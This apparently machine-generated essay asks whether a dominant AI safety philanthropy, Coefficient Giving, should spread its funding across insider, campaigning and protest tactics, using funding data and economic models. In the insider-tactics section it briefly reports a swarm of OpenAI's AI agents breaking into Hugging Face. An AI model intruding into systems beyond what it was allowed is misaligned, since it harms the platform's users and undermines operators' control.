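# Should a dominant AI safety funder deliberately diversify tactics?

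## The funder, the tactics and the choice it faces

AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems. Governments and AI companies pay for part of this work, and charitable donors pay for much of the rest. Most of the charitable money passes through one American philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The people who do the work disagree about how to get results. Some advise officials and AI companies, some try to win over the public, and a few hold sit-ins at the companies' doors. A funder of Coefficient's size can deliberately pay for a mix of these tactics, including some it considers less likely to work, or back the approach it judges best.

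A donor with $50,000 hardly faces this question. She can look at what others already support and pick the best use for one more grant. If she prefers policy research to protest, the protest groups won't notice the loss, and if she is wrong, donors with other opinions make up for it.

Coefficient can't reason this way, because moving 5% of its 2025 AI safety grants from one tactic to another would redirect about $20 million. That is more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave away that year. Coefficient's choices also affect which organizations exist. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked its chief executive, Alexander Berger, whether groups like the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research would exist without philanthropic money, and Berger answered that they clearly would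 not.

A dominant funder (one whose money many grantees could not replace if it left) also has to consider spillovers, the effects of one tactic on the work of another, in a way that other funders don't. Suppose a blockade makes officials warier of everyone who talks about AI risk. A small donor who paid for the blockade may never be affected, but Coefficient would be, because it also funds many of the researchers and policy advisers whom the officials would stop calling. Spillovers can also help. If a loud campaign makes a policy institute's proposals look moderate, Coefficient's grant to the institute achieves more.

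### Insider, outsider and disruptive tactics

Insider tactics rely on access. They include advising officials, working with AI companies, doing policy research and placing staff in government. Redwood's work with OpenAI is a recent example. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyze the breach. OpenAI would be very unlikely to invite a protest group to do that work. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, according to Smith.

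Outsider tactics put public pressure on decision-makers by lawful, conventional means, such as advertising, permitted marches and mass lobbying. Disruptive tactics, such as blockades and occupations, interrupt normal business. Both were used in San Francisco on 19 November 2026, the day that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, began trading on the New York Stock Exchange. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes a rally outside the company's headquarters at which former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers urged the public to demand more regulation. The rally was called Stop RSI, after recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop further AI systems without human involvement. At noon, members of a second group, Stop AI, sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested and cited four of them at the building owner's request.

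These labels fit actions better than organizations. ControlAI, a campaign group, holds no demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes its approach as more of an "inside game" and its main success as getting British MPs and Lords to sign a statement about extinction risk. Yet ControlAI also uses outsider tactics, such as buying advertising and once hiring a blimp to fly over an AI summit. PauseAI holds lawful protests. Stop AI says its founders left PauseAI to start their own group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action.

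Hunger strikes are harder to classify. In late November Elliot Callender stopped eating outside Anthropic's offices, and Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him on the "bad press" that a strike of more than 40 days would bring the company. A hunger strike obstructs nobody, so it isn't disruptive in the sense above, but it is hardly conventional either. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, groups it with barricades as "drastic measures" and sees a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to such measures. Violence falls outside all three categories, and the funding question does not cover it.

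### Coefficient Giving and its share of the money

Coefficient grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna started in 2011. Good Ventures supplies money, while Coefficient researches causes, finds grantees and decides what to support, in global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* lists Tuna as chair of Coefficient's board and Moskovitz as a member. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) names Good Ventures as its largest funding partner. It reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million came from other donors, so roughly four-fifths still came from Good Ventures.

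Coefficient has funded AI safety since 2015. The table compares its grants in that field with those of the other main philanthropic funders, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
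| Six smaller funders | 29 | 50 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 56% |

Coefficient supplied about 70% of the listed money in 2025 and would supply 55 to 60% in 2026. If it had left in 2025, the other funders would have had to give more than three and a half times as much to keep the total the same. In 2026 they would have to give more than twice as much. Coefficient's share falls mainly because of Longview, which advises wealthy donors on their giving, and the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is unlikely to fund campaigns against the company. Without the foundation's money, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be about 65%.

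All of these figures are estimates, and the second column is much less certain than the first. Coefficient's 2025 figure counts only its published grants. Longview's 2026 figure is roughly double what it moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion for all causes will go to AI safety. Some money is counted twice because funders on the list give to one another. For instance, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes small grants of its own. Removing the double counting would lower the total and slightly raise Coefficient's share.

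The $1 billion expected from Coefficient is the most important figure, but it is uncertain. Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, so AI safety would have to receive half of that, up from about two-fifths in 2025. That is possible, but Berger warned in his March letter that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" in 2026, because his staff might spend their time starting organizations that could use more money later. If Coefficient gave AI safety $600 million instead, its share would be about 43%, still far ahead of Longview's.

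A percentage also misses some of the dependence, because a good part of what people read about Coefficient's choices comes from its grantees. Transformer, a publication that covers AI politics, disclosed in its guide to the protest groups that Coefficient is its main funder. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, the career-advice group 80,000 Hours calls Coefficient the largest funder in the field and its own primary funder.

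### What Anthropic's flotation may change

Anthropic's stock market debut could end this dominance. The company sold shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out how much of that may reach charity. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Employees have also pledged stock, and the company matches their pledges with more. TechCrunch valued the fund, the pledges and the match at $156 billion when the shares stood near $95; at the 23 November price they came to about $144 billion. Neither total includes the largest promise by individuals, which comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders. They say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable".

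If 7% of the $144 billion went to AI safety, it would yield about $1 billion a year, as much as Coefficient may give in 2026. This assumes donors would spend 10% of their assets a year, the rate Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, assumed in her forecast of AI philanthropy. Nobody knows whether 7% is a reasonable guess, since the donors have mostly not chosen their causes.

The money will also come late. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Somebody then has to choose the grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks much of the new money might take years to spend.

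The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new 'public good' fund* reports that the Public Benefit Fund may not use any of its Anthropic stock for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic separately gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But a company-owned fund seems unlikely to pay people to block the company's entrances. Employees are freer to choose what they fund, and some may well support campaigners, but new money will probably reach insider work first and disruptive work last, if at all.

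Some of the new philanthropic money may pass through Coefficient. Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new philanthropy, along with the OpenAI Foundation. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". He may be right about its share of the money but underestimate its influence. If the new donors take Coefficient's advice, there will be more funders but about as many independent judgments as before.

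Old and new donors are also both exposed to a fall in the value of AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though a spokesperson has said that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, likewise argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. A second large funder offers little protection if it runs short of money at the same time as the first. Through at least 2027, other funders probably couldn't replace Coefficient's money if it left.

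### Four things Coefficient could do

"Diversify" is a loose word, and four different policies tend to get mixed up under it or against it:

1. Coefficient funds several tactics itself.
2. It helps other funders to do so.
3. It funds what it prefers and leaves the gap to others.
4. It backs one line and discourages the rest.

To fund several tactics itself, Coefficient would need a tactical portfolio, meaning a set of grants that covers different tactics, including some it would not choose on its own best estimate of what works. Coefficient already describes its AI giving as diversified and says that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well. But most of the variety it describes is not in tactics. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, write that they support experts who disagree with them and with each other, and mention two studies by grantees that pointed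 in opposite directions on whether language models help people to make pathogens. A funder can support that kind of disagreement and still put every dollar into insider work. The essay's long list of valuable work includes model testing, technical standards and fellowships. It also includes journalism and public awareness, which reach people other than officials and companies, but not protest.

Helping other funders means giving up control over which grants they make. Lightcone Commons, a fund that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, has initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, and selects grants through its own process. When Open Philanthropy changed its name, The Chronicle of Philanthropy described a different service, free advice for people who want to donate large sums. Such advice brings in more money, but it also applies one organization's judgment to that money unless the adviser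 is willing to recommend work it would not fund itself. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to launch new AI safety initiatives, may widen the range of groups without widening the range of funders.

Leaving the gap to others costs Coefficient the least, and it works well if other funders fill it. Coefficient would have to check, tactic by tactic, whether they do. Tallinn, for example, wants restrictions on AI such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, but his fund expects to give only about $30 million in 2026. Another problem is that if Coefficient passes over a campaign group because the work lies outside its expertise, a new donor may conclude that the group is bad and stay away too.

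Discouragement goes further than leaving the gap. Coefficient would advise donors against a tactic, attach conditions to its grants, or criticize the tactic in public. The two policies look the same in a grants database, which would list no money for blockades under either. They differ when Stop AI finds another donor, because only a funder pursuing discouragement would try to talk that donor out of giving. The case for doing so relies on the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can start a project alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful projects go ahead too often. If Coefficient believed that blockades damage everyone else's work, declining to fund them would not be enough to protect that work.

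Coefficient could set a different policy for each tactic. In the same year, it could fund lawful public campaigns, leave hunger strikers to other donors and warn people against blockades. Evidence that blockades backfire would then be relevant to the warning but not to the campaign grants.

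## Models in favor of funding several tactics

Suppose a funder must divide 100 between insider work, which relies on access to officials and companies, and outsider work, which relies on public pressure. It believes that only one of them works, with probability 0.6 for insider work and 0.4 for outsider work. The tactic that works produces progress equal to the square root of the money spent on it, so 25 buys 5 units of progress and 100 buys 10. Money spent on the other tactic produces nothing.

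Backing insiders alone yields 10 units with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4, which averages 6.0. Backing outsiders alone averages 4.0. If the funder gives x to insiders and the rest to outsiders, the average return is

0.6√x + 0.4√(100 − x)

and it peaks where an extra dollar would add as much on one side as on the other. At that point insiders get (0.6 ÷ 0.4)², or 2.25 times, as much as outsiders. The best split is therefore about 69 to 31. It averages 7.2, a fifth more than backing insiders alone.

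### Diminishing returns

Splitting the money helps only because returns grow with its square root. Moving 31 from insiders to outsiders lowers the average return from insiders by only 1.0, because they still have 69. It adds 2.2 from outsiders, because this is the first money they receive. If returns were proportional to money, each dollar moved would swap a 0.6 chance of doing some good for a 0.4 chance of doing the same amount of good, so the funder should put all 100 on insiders, however unsure it was.

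Insider work seems likely to have diminishing returns. Few people understand both machine learning and legislation, officials have limited time for meetings, and a funder tends to make its best grants first. Outsider work may instead have increasing returns, since a march of 50,000 people might achieve a great deal even if a march of 500 would achieve nothing.

All the inputs are guesses. The 0.6 is one funder's judgment, and another could defend 0.4 or 0.8. The square root is a convenient way to represent diminishing returns, but nobody knows the true curve for either tactic. Both tactics could work, or neither could. The table keeps the square root and varies only the probability that insider work is the tactic that works.

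| Probability for insider work | Best split, insider to outsider | Return from best split | Return from insiders alone | Return from equal shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50 to 50 | 7.07 | 5.0 | 7.07 |
| 0.6 | 69 to 31 | 7.21 | 6.0 | 7.07 |
| 0.75 | 90 to 10 | 7.91 | 7.5 | 7.07 |
| 0.9 | 99 to 1 | 9.06 | 9.0 | 7.07 |

Equal shares return 7.07 in every row, because whichever tactic works gets 50. If the insider tactic has a 0.6 probability of working, that is only 2% less than the best split returns. At 0.75, equal shares return less than backing insiders alone. A funder who splits the money evenly because nobody knows what works is treating the odds as 50 to 50, which is a much more specific belief than not knowing.

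### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy used a version of this argument to choose between causes. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), its co-founder Karnofsky explained why it put substantial money behind several "worldviews" at once. A worldview is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving. Someone who thinks chickens matter morally, for example, has reason to fund farm animal welfare ahead of malaria nets.

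He began with the case against diversifying. By his estimate, campaigns to get hens out of cages did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best malaria charity if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's, and no good if hens don't count. With a gap that large, a funder should back the hen campaigns even if hens probably don't count. Investors diversify partly to avoid bankruptcy, but a foundation faces no comparable penalty if all its grants fail.

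Karnofsky's case for diversifying requires that the funder find several worldviews highly plausible, with reasonably similar expected value, and that returns diminish strongly within each. He guessed that in causes like AI risk, past a certain point, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. For example, a funder might consider ten worldviews, where $1 million achieves 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving $10 million to the best one would then achieve 5 × 2 = 10 units, while giving $1 million to each would achieve 5 + 9 = 14.

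His guess implies that returns diminish faster than on a square-root curve, where ten times the money accomplishes about three times as much. If insider and outsider work followed his curve, the best split at odds of 0.6 to 0.4 would be about 64 to 36, and it would accomplish 36% more than backing insiders alone, compared with 20% more on the square-root curve. In 2016, though, he was guessing about whole causes, and he thought tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in each. AI safety now receives far more than that, and his figure may not describe single tactics within it.

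Karnofsky did not recommend equal shares, and he thought diversification made no sense for an individual giving $100,000 a year or for anyone highly confident in one cause. He gave two other reasons to diversify. Working in several causes keeps trained staff in each, so the funder can expand one quickly if it changes its mind. It also makes the funder's record easier to judge, since a foundation that makes one long-shot bet learns little about its judgment when the bet fails. Both reasons apply to tactics. For example, a funder that has never employed anyone who understands campaigning will be slow to start if it decides in 2028 that campaigns work.

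Another of his arguments applies less well to tactics. He imagined people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They would probably agree that whoever ends up with most of the money should spend some of it on the others' priorities. Disagreements about AI tactics are mostly about how to reach a shared goal, so there is less to bargain over. There is still some room to bargain, because some protesters want AI development to stop altogether and many insiders don't.

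Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that giving each worldview a fixed budget leads a funder to value the same things inconsistently. Suppose a foundation sets fixed annual budgets for animals and people. In the first year, the money that buys a year of human life could instead spare 100 hens, and in the second it could spare 1,000. Moving some money toward people in the first year and toward animals in the second could have achieved more for both causes. Sempere accepts that trading between worldviews might fix this but regards such fixes as hacks. Sempere also admits to knowing little about Open Philanthropy's inner workings and thinks its scheme was probably more sophisticated than this simple version.

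Treating diversification as a bargain between several sets of values doesn't justify fixed budgets for tactics, even though such a bargain need not produce one consistent exchange rate. When insiders and outsiders are two routes to the same result, the funder has one goal and should move money whenever a dollar would do more elsewhere. In the example, equal shares would waste money every year, because the last dollar given to insiders does 1.5 times as much good as the last dollar given to outsiders.

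### Parallel attempts

A funder can also back several routes at once to find out early which is best. The economist Richard Nelson studied this approach at RAND, a research organization that worked on weapons development for the US Air Force. According to his paper *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), parallel projects were most clearly worthwhile when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

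He published a fuller version in 1961, and Scherer (2011) retells its worked example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the design turns out well, and finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. With probability 0.6 it turns out badly, and finishing it costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish a good one if there is one.

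| Strategy | Expected cost, $ million | Expected months | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building two prototypes costs less overall and takes less time than building one. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having a good design from 0.40 to 0.64, which saves more than $10 million later.

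The last row reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson compared only simultaneous attempts. The Air Force could build one prototype, drop it if it turned out badly, and then try another. This is the cheapest and slowest plan in the table, and the best one if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars. A funder choosing between tactics faces the same tradeoff between money and time. It has time to try insiders first and campaigners afterward if it expects the rules for AI to stay unsettled for decades, but not if it thinks governments will settle them in the next two or three years.

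Scherer's most famous example is the atomic bomb. American authorities at first supported five ways of producing its fissile material, each with an expected cost of about $100 million, and took four of them into production. In December 1941, centrifugal separation was one of the two leading methods, but it proved intractable, and the authorities canceled its production plant less than a year later. A program that had backed only the centrifuge would have lost that time.

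Three features of the fighter example may not carry over to tactics. The Air Force learns for certain, after 20 months, whether a design is good. It then stops diversifying and finishes one aircraft, so Nelson's model supports making small grants to several tactics and then concentrating funding, not keeping a permanent mix. Finally, a bad prototype only wastes money, whereas a campaign that goes badly can make officials harder to persuade.

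*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplicated research is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms may still do too much of it. One large funder can avoid that waste more easily than twenty small ones because it can see most of the field's grants.

### Tactics that fail together

Nelson's gain depends on the two prototypes succeeding or failing independently. If a single hidden flaw determined whether both succeeded, the second prototype would add $10 million to the cost and leave the chance of a good design at 0.40.

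Tactics can share a flaw in the same way. A funder that pays lawyers to draft a licensing bill and also pays for marches supporting it has backed an insider and an outsider tactic, but both fail if the legislature never votes on the bill. A wider shared flaw would be that no government can restrain AI companies while its rivals race ahead. Suppose the funder gives this a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 between the two tactics in the old proportion, 0.3 to 0.2. The best split is still 69 to 31, but the gain over backing insiders alone falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Splitting the money now cuts the chance of achieving nothing from 70% to 50%, compared with a cut from 40% to zero without the shared flaw.

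When one funder chooses every grant, the grants are more likely to share flaws. Scherer warns that parallel attempts are less valuable when a single organization launches them all and favors certain broad approaches. Karnofsky acknowledges this problem at his own foundation, whose causes share elements of reasoning. To hedge well, a dominant funder would need tactics that rely on different assumptions about how AI policy changes. Tactics with different labels, such as "research", "advocacy" and "protest", may still share assumptions.

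### Learning from several attempts

In the square-root example, the funder never finds out which tactic works. If it did, it could put its whole budget of 100 behind that tactic and earn 10 rather than 7.2. It could spend up to 48 on finding out and still match the 69 to 31 split, because the square root of the remaining 52 is also 7.2.

That calculation assumes a perfect test. A test that gave the right answer four times out of five would be worth at most 24, and one that was right three times out of five would be worth at most about 3. Unless results are clear, then, learning is not a strong argument for trying several tactics. The results of campaigns are hard to interpret. A bill may pass after a year of lobbying, advertising and marches, but also after a frightening accident, and each group will claim the credit. Smaller outcomes, such as whether officials return calls or how many legislators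 sign a statement, are easier to interpret, but they show only that a tactic reached somebody, not that it made AI safer.

Scherer found that trying projects in sequence becomes more attractive when one project's results improve the chances of later ones. In one of his calculations, each project had a 5% chance of success and the goal was a 95% chance of at least one success. The cheapest plan over six periods was to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects. In another calculation, spreading attempts over two periods was much more profitable than running them all at once, and adding a third or fourth period helped little. A funder following this pattern would start with small grants to several tactics, then give much more to the ones that did well.

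The funder would have to keep the other groups running while it waited. Organizers find other jobs and volunteers drift away, so a campaign that loses its funding in 2027 may no longer exist to expand in 2029. Karnofsky's point about keeping options open is strongest here, although a modest grant is often enough and a third of the budget is rarely necessary.

### Dividing labor among inquirers

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher (1990) asks why a whole community shouldn't adopt the method that each of its members thinks best. In his example, chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule can use X-ray photographs or build models out of toy parts. They all agree that X-rays give a better chance, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

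In his model, N chemists choose between methods with potentials p₁ and p₂, which are the chances that each would succeed with unlimited effort. With n chemists at work, a method's chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly it responds to effort. For simplicity he assumes that both methods can't succeed. The community's chance is greatest when the number using the better method is

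n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k.

With 100 chemists and potentials of 0.6 and 0.4, the best division depends heavily on k. If 14 chemists are enough to realize half of a method's potential (k = 0.05), the best division is 54 to 46. If it takes 69 (k = 0.01), the best division is 70 to 30, close to the square-root result. If it takes 173 (k = 0.004), all 100 should use the better method. The best choice for the funder in the example could likewise be anything from a nearly even split to funding only one tactic, since nobody knows how quickly insider or outsider work responds to money.

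Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where the first few workers achieve little, the next ones a lot, and the last ones little again. This may be a better model of public campaigning. If each method needs 50 workers to reach its full potential, a community of 100 can fully staff both and should divide evenly. If each needs all 100, a 69 to 31 split gives a chance of success of about 0.55, compared with 0.60 for putting everyone on the better method, so partial support for a second tactic is worse than none.

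The need for critical mass strengthens the case for diversifying when the funder is dominant. Kitcher observed that a chemist who switches to a neglected method can't make it productive alone, but a laboratory director who brings the whole staff along might. A donor with $50,000 is in the chemist's position. Coefficient could take a neglected tactic past its critical mass in one year, but it might achieve nothing useful if it spread token grants for that tactic across a dozen small groups.

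Kitcher separated believing a theory from pursuing it, and argued that a community may need some members to work on the theory that everybody thinks less likely. Coefficient's staff could likewise think insider work is the best bet and still fund campaigners without contradicting themselves. Self-interest may also spread researchers across methods. Chemists competing for a prize would drift toward the less crowded method, where fewer people would share the prize, and under favorable conditions they would divide roughly in proportion to each method's odds of success. A 60 to 40 split returns 7.18 in the square-root example, almost as much as the best split. But donors have no such prize to compete for, and Kitcher found that in large communities self-interest can keep everyone on the better method.

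Time pressure may also weaken the case for funding several tactics. In Kitcher's model of choosing between theories, the community can put everyone on the likelier theory now, or divide and wait for evidence to settle which is true. Suppose the theories have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a true theory has an even chance of being proved. Dividing is better only if a settled answer later is worth more than 40% as much as having backed the right theory from the start. That condition is easy to meet in science, because a theory proved in 1960 is still useful in 1990. It may be hard to meet in AI policy, since proof in 2035 that campaigns would have worked in 2027 would be worth little.

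The model assumes that everyone knows each method's chances of success. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticized it, and Weisberg's project *Division of Cognitive Labor* instead treats research approaches as a landscape of better and worse spots that scientists discover only by exploring. That is closer to the position of a funder who doesn't know what a large AI campaign would achieve. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of Kitcher's model and its successors, attributes many of the benefits to diversity among the people doing the work. Money alone might not produce that diversity if the same few grantmakers pick every group.

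### What other funders already pay for

Kitcher's chemists care about the community's total division of effort, and a funder should too. If other donors already give 20 to outsider work, the funder's 100 brings the field's total to 120. The best mix is still 69% insider, or 83 for insiders and 37 for outsiders, so the funder should give 83 to insiders and only 17 to outsiders.

Adding that 17 also matters much less than the original 31 did. If the funder gives everything to insiders, the field's average return is 7.79, and adding the 17 raises it to 7.90, or by about 1%. If other donors gave 44 to outsiders, the funder should give outsiders nothing. A moderate amount of money from other donors removes most of the reason to diversify, so a funder should check what others pay for before debating its own portfolio.

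Coefficient is so large that other funders can rarely give outsider work its full share. At the example's odds of 0.6 to 0.4, outsider work should get about 31% of all AI safety money. In 2025 that would have been around $170 million, but the other main funders together gave about $154 million to all AI safety work. Even if all of that had gone to outsiders, Coefficient would still have needed to add $16 million. In 2026 the other funders would have to spend about 70% of their expected money on outsider work for Coefficient to spend nothing on it. These sums depend on the odds, which are guesses. At 0.9 to 0.1, outsider work should get about 1% of the field's money, which a few small donors could easily provide.

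### Brainard and uncertain instruments

Economists who advise central banks have a similar argument for using several tools. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) showed that a policymaker who doesn't know how strongly each tool works should generally use all of them, even to hit a single target.

Suppose officials want to raise some quantity by 60 and judge themselves by the square of the miss. One unit of tool A or tool B raises it by 1 on average, but the standard deviation of that effect is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. Using 60 units of A hits the target on average and has an expected squared miss of 900. Using only 48 falls short on average but reduces the expected squared miss to 720, because every unit adds variability. Using 40 of A and 10 of B reduces it to 600. Adding some of the less reliable tool helps because its errors partly cancel those of the better one.

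This holds only while the errors are fairly independent. Even a moderate correlation of 0.5 between the effects of A and B removes the whole benefit of using both, and the officials should then use only A. If the correlation were stronger, it would be worth using B in reverse to offset A. This is another version of the problem of tactics that fail together.

The more unreliable B is, the less of it the officials should use. With a standard deviation of 5 and independent errors, the best ratio of A to B is 100 to 1. This is close to the advice of Williams, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, he recommends relying on the least uncertain tool and turning to others only after using it as fully as possible. A funder who followed his advice and considered insider work more predictable would fund campaigns only after running out of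 good insider grants.

Brainard's model suits a central bank better than an AI safety funder. As Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver explain in *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024), the policymaker in the model dislikes overshooting the target as much as undershooting it. That is reasonable for inflation, but a funder who thinks the world does far too little about AI risk isn't much worried about doing too much, so it has less reason to hold back. It might still worry about pushing so hard that the result is a badly drafted law.

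Caution can also backfire when others expect it. Dupraz and colleagues argue that if firms know a central bank will respond weakly to inflation, they expect higher prices and raise their own. The bank then has to do as much as a bolder one would, and inflation ends up further from its target. Similarly, a company that expects a funder to pay only for token pressure could wait for the campaign to end.

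### When one tactic damages another

In the models of Nelson, Kitcher and Brainard, using one method never makes another less effective. But outsider work might make insider work less effective if it made officials warier.

Suppose that any funding for outsiders cuts the value of insider work by a fixed fraction. With a loss of 10%, the best split is 65 to 35 and returns 6.7, compared with 6.0 from insiders alone. With a loss of 25%, the best split returns only 6.02. When the loss passes about 25.5%, the best grant to outsiders drops abruptly from 44 to zero.

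The threshold depends on the damage arriving all at once. One notorious blockade might do damage that way, but advertising would more plausibly do damage in proportion to its scale. Suppose the loss grows steadily with the money spent on outsiders and reaches 25% at 31. Then the best grant to outsiders is about 7, and the funder gets 6.5. If damage grows this way and the return follows a square root, some outsider work is always worth funding, because the first dollars do a lot of good and little harm.

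If a positive spillover made insider work 10% more valuable, the best split would return 7.7. Experiments on how radical groups affect moderate ones can test whether the real effect is a gain or a loss, and how large it is.

The source of a grant can matter as much as its use. An official may distrust a policy institute because the foundation behind it also funds protesters. If a separate funder paid the protesters, that reason for distrust would disappear, and the return would go back up to 7.2. But a nominally independent fund that gets its money from Coefficient, or from Moskovitz personally, may not convince an official who looks up the donors.

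A separate funder doesn't help if the tactic itself causes the damage. Officials who stop taking meetings because protesters blocked their building will do so no matter who paid the protesters. More independent funders could even make such damage more likely, since only one of them has to approve the blockade. This is the worry behind the unilateralist's curse.

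## Models in favor of one central judgment

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the curse with a short mathematical model. Several people could each launch the same project. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts on her own estimate of the project's value. The estimates contain random errors, which are as likely to be too low as too high. If the project would do harm, most of the group will probably see that, but anyone who overestimates its value by enough will launch it.

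Take a project with a true value of −1, where 0 means that it does neither good nor harm. Five funders each estimate its value, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A funder pays if her estimate comes out above zero, so she has to be too optimistic by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. She declines the other 84% of the time, and all five decline 0.84⁵, or 42%, of the time. At least one of them therefore pays for the project 58% of the time. In general, if each of N funders has a chance p of making the mistake, somebody makes it with probability

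1 − (1 − p)^N

which comes to 82% for ten funders and 97% for twenty.

The problem arises because the highest estimate decides, even though none of these funders is selfish or biased. As the number of independent estimates grows, their average gets closer to the truth, but the highest one gets further above it. Economists call the same problem at auctions the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

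The curse is strongest when a project is mildly harmful or hard to judge. At least one of five funders would back a project worth −0.5 about 84% of the time, but a project worth −2 only 11% of the time, because nearly every funder would see that it is bad. If the estimates are poorer, with a standard deviation of 3, a single funder would back the project worth −1 37% of the time, and at least one of five would do so 90% of the time. Forecasts of what a political campaign will achieve are probably at least that poor.

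A reader called Ofer applied the argument to AI safety in the comments on Murphy's *Proposal* (2022), which called for fields like it to draw on more funders. If 99 of 100 funders think a project would do harm and one disagrees, the project still goes ahead. Ofer's examples included outreach campaigns, campaigns for regulation, and published analyses of the most promising ways to build human-level AI. The grantmaking platform Manifund already has something close to this arrangement. Individuals called regrantors "make independent calls", according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and grants can go out within days. But Manifund publishes everything, so other funders can see what the regrantors are doing.

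### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" and suggest several ways to follow it. Under this principle, people who could act alone for the common good should do so less often, by enough to cancel the bias toward acting.

The obvious remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This takes time, the people involved may not know who else is considering the project, and they may still disagree afterward. Grantmakers also often stop investigating an application once it is clearly too weak to fund, before they know whether it would do harm. Their doubts may concern the applicant's character, which few people want to discuss in writing with many other funders. Even so, a little communication would prevent some mistakes. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* describes donors who backed projects because they felt sure that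 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, would also have funded them, but more slowly. The fund had already rejected several of those projects. The post also includes a counterexample, in which a grantmaker was still investigating worries about an applicant when another funder made the grant, and none of the worries came true.

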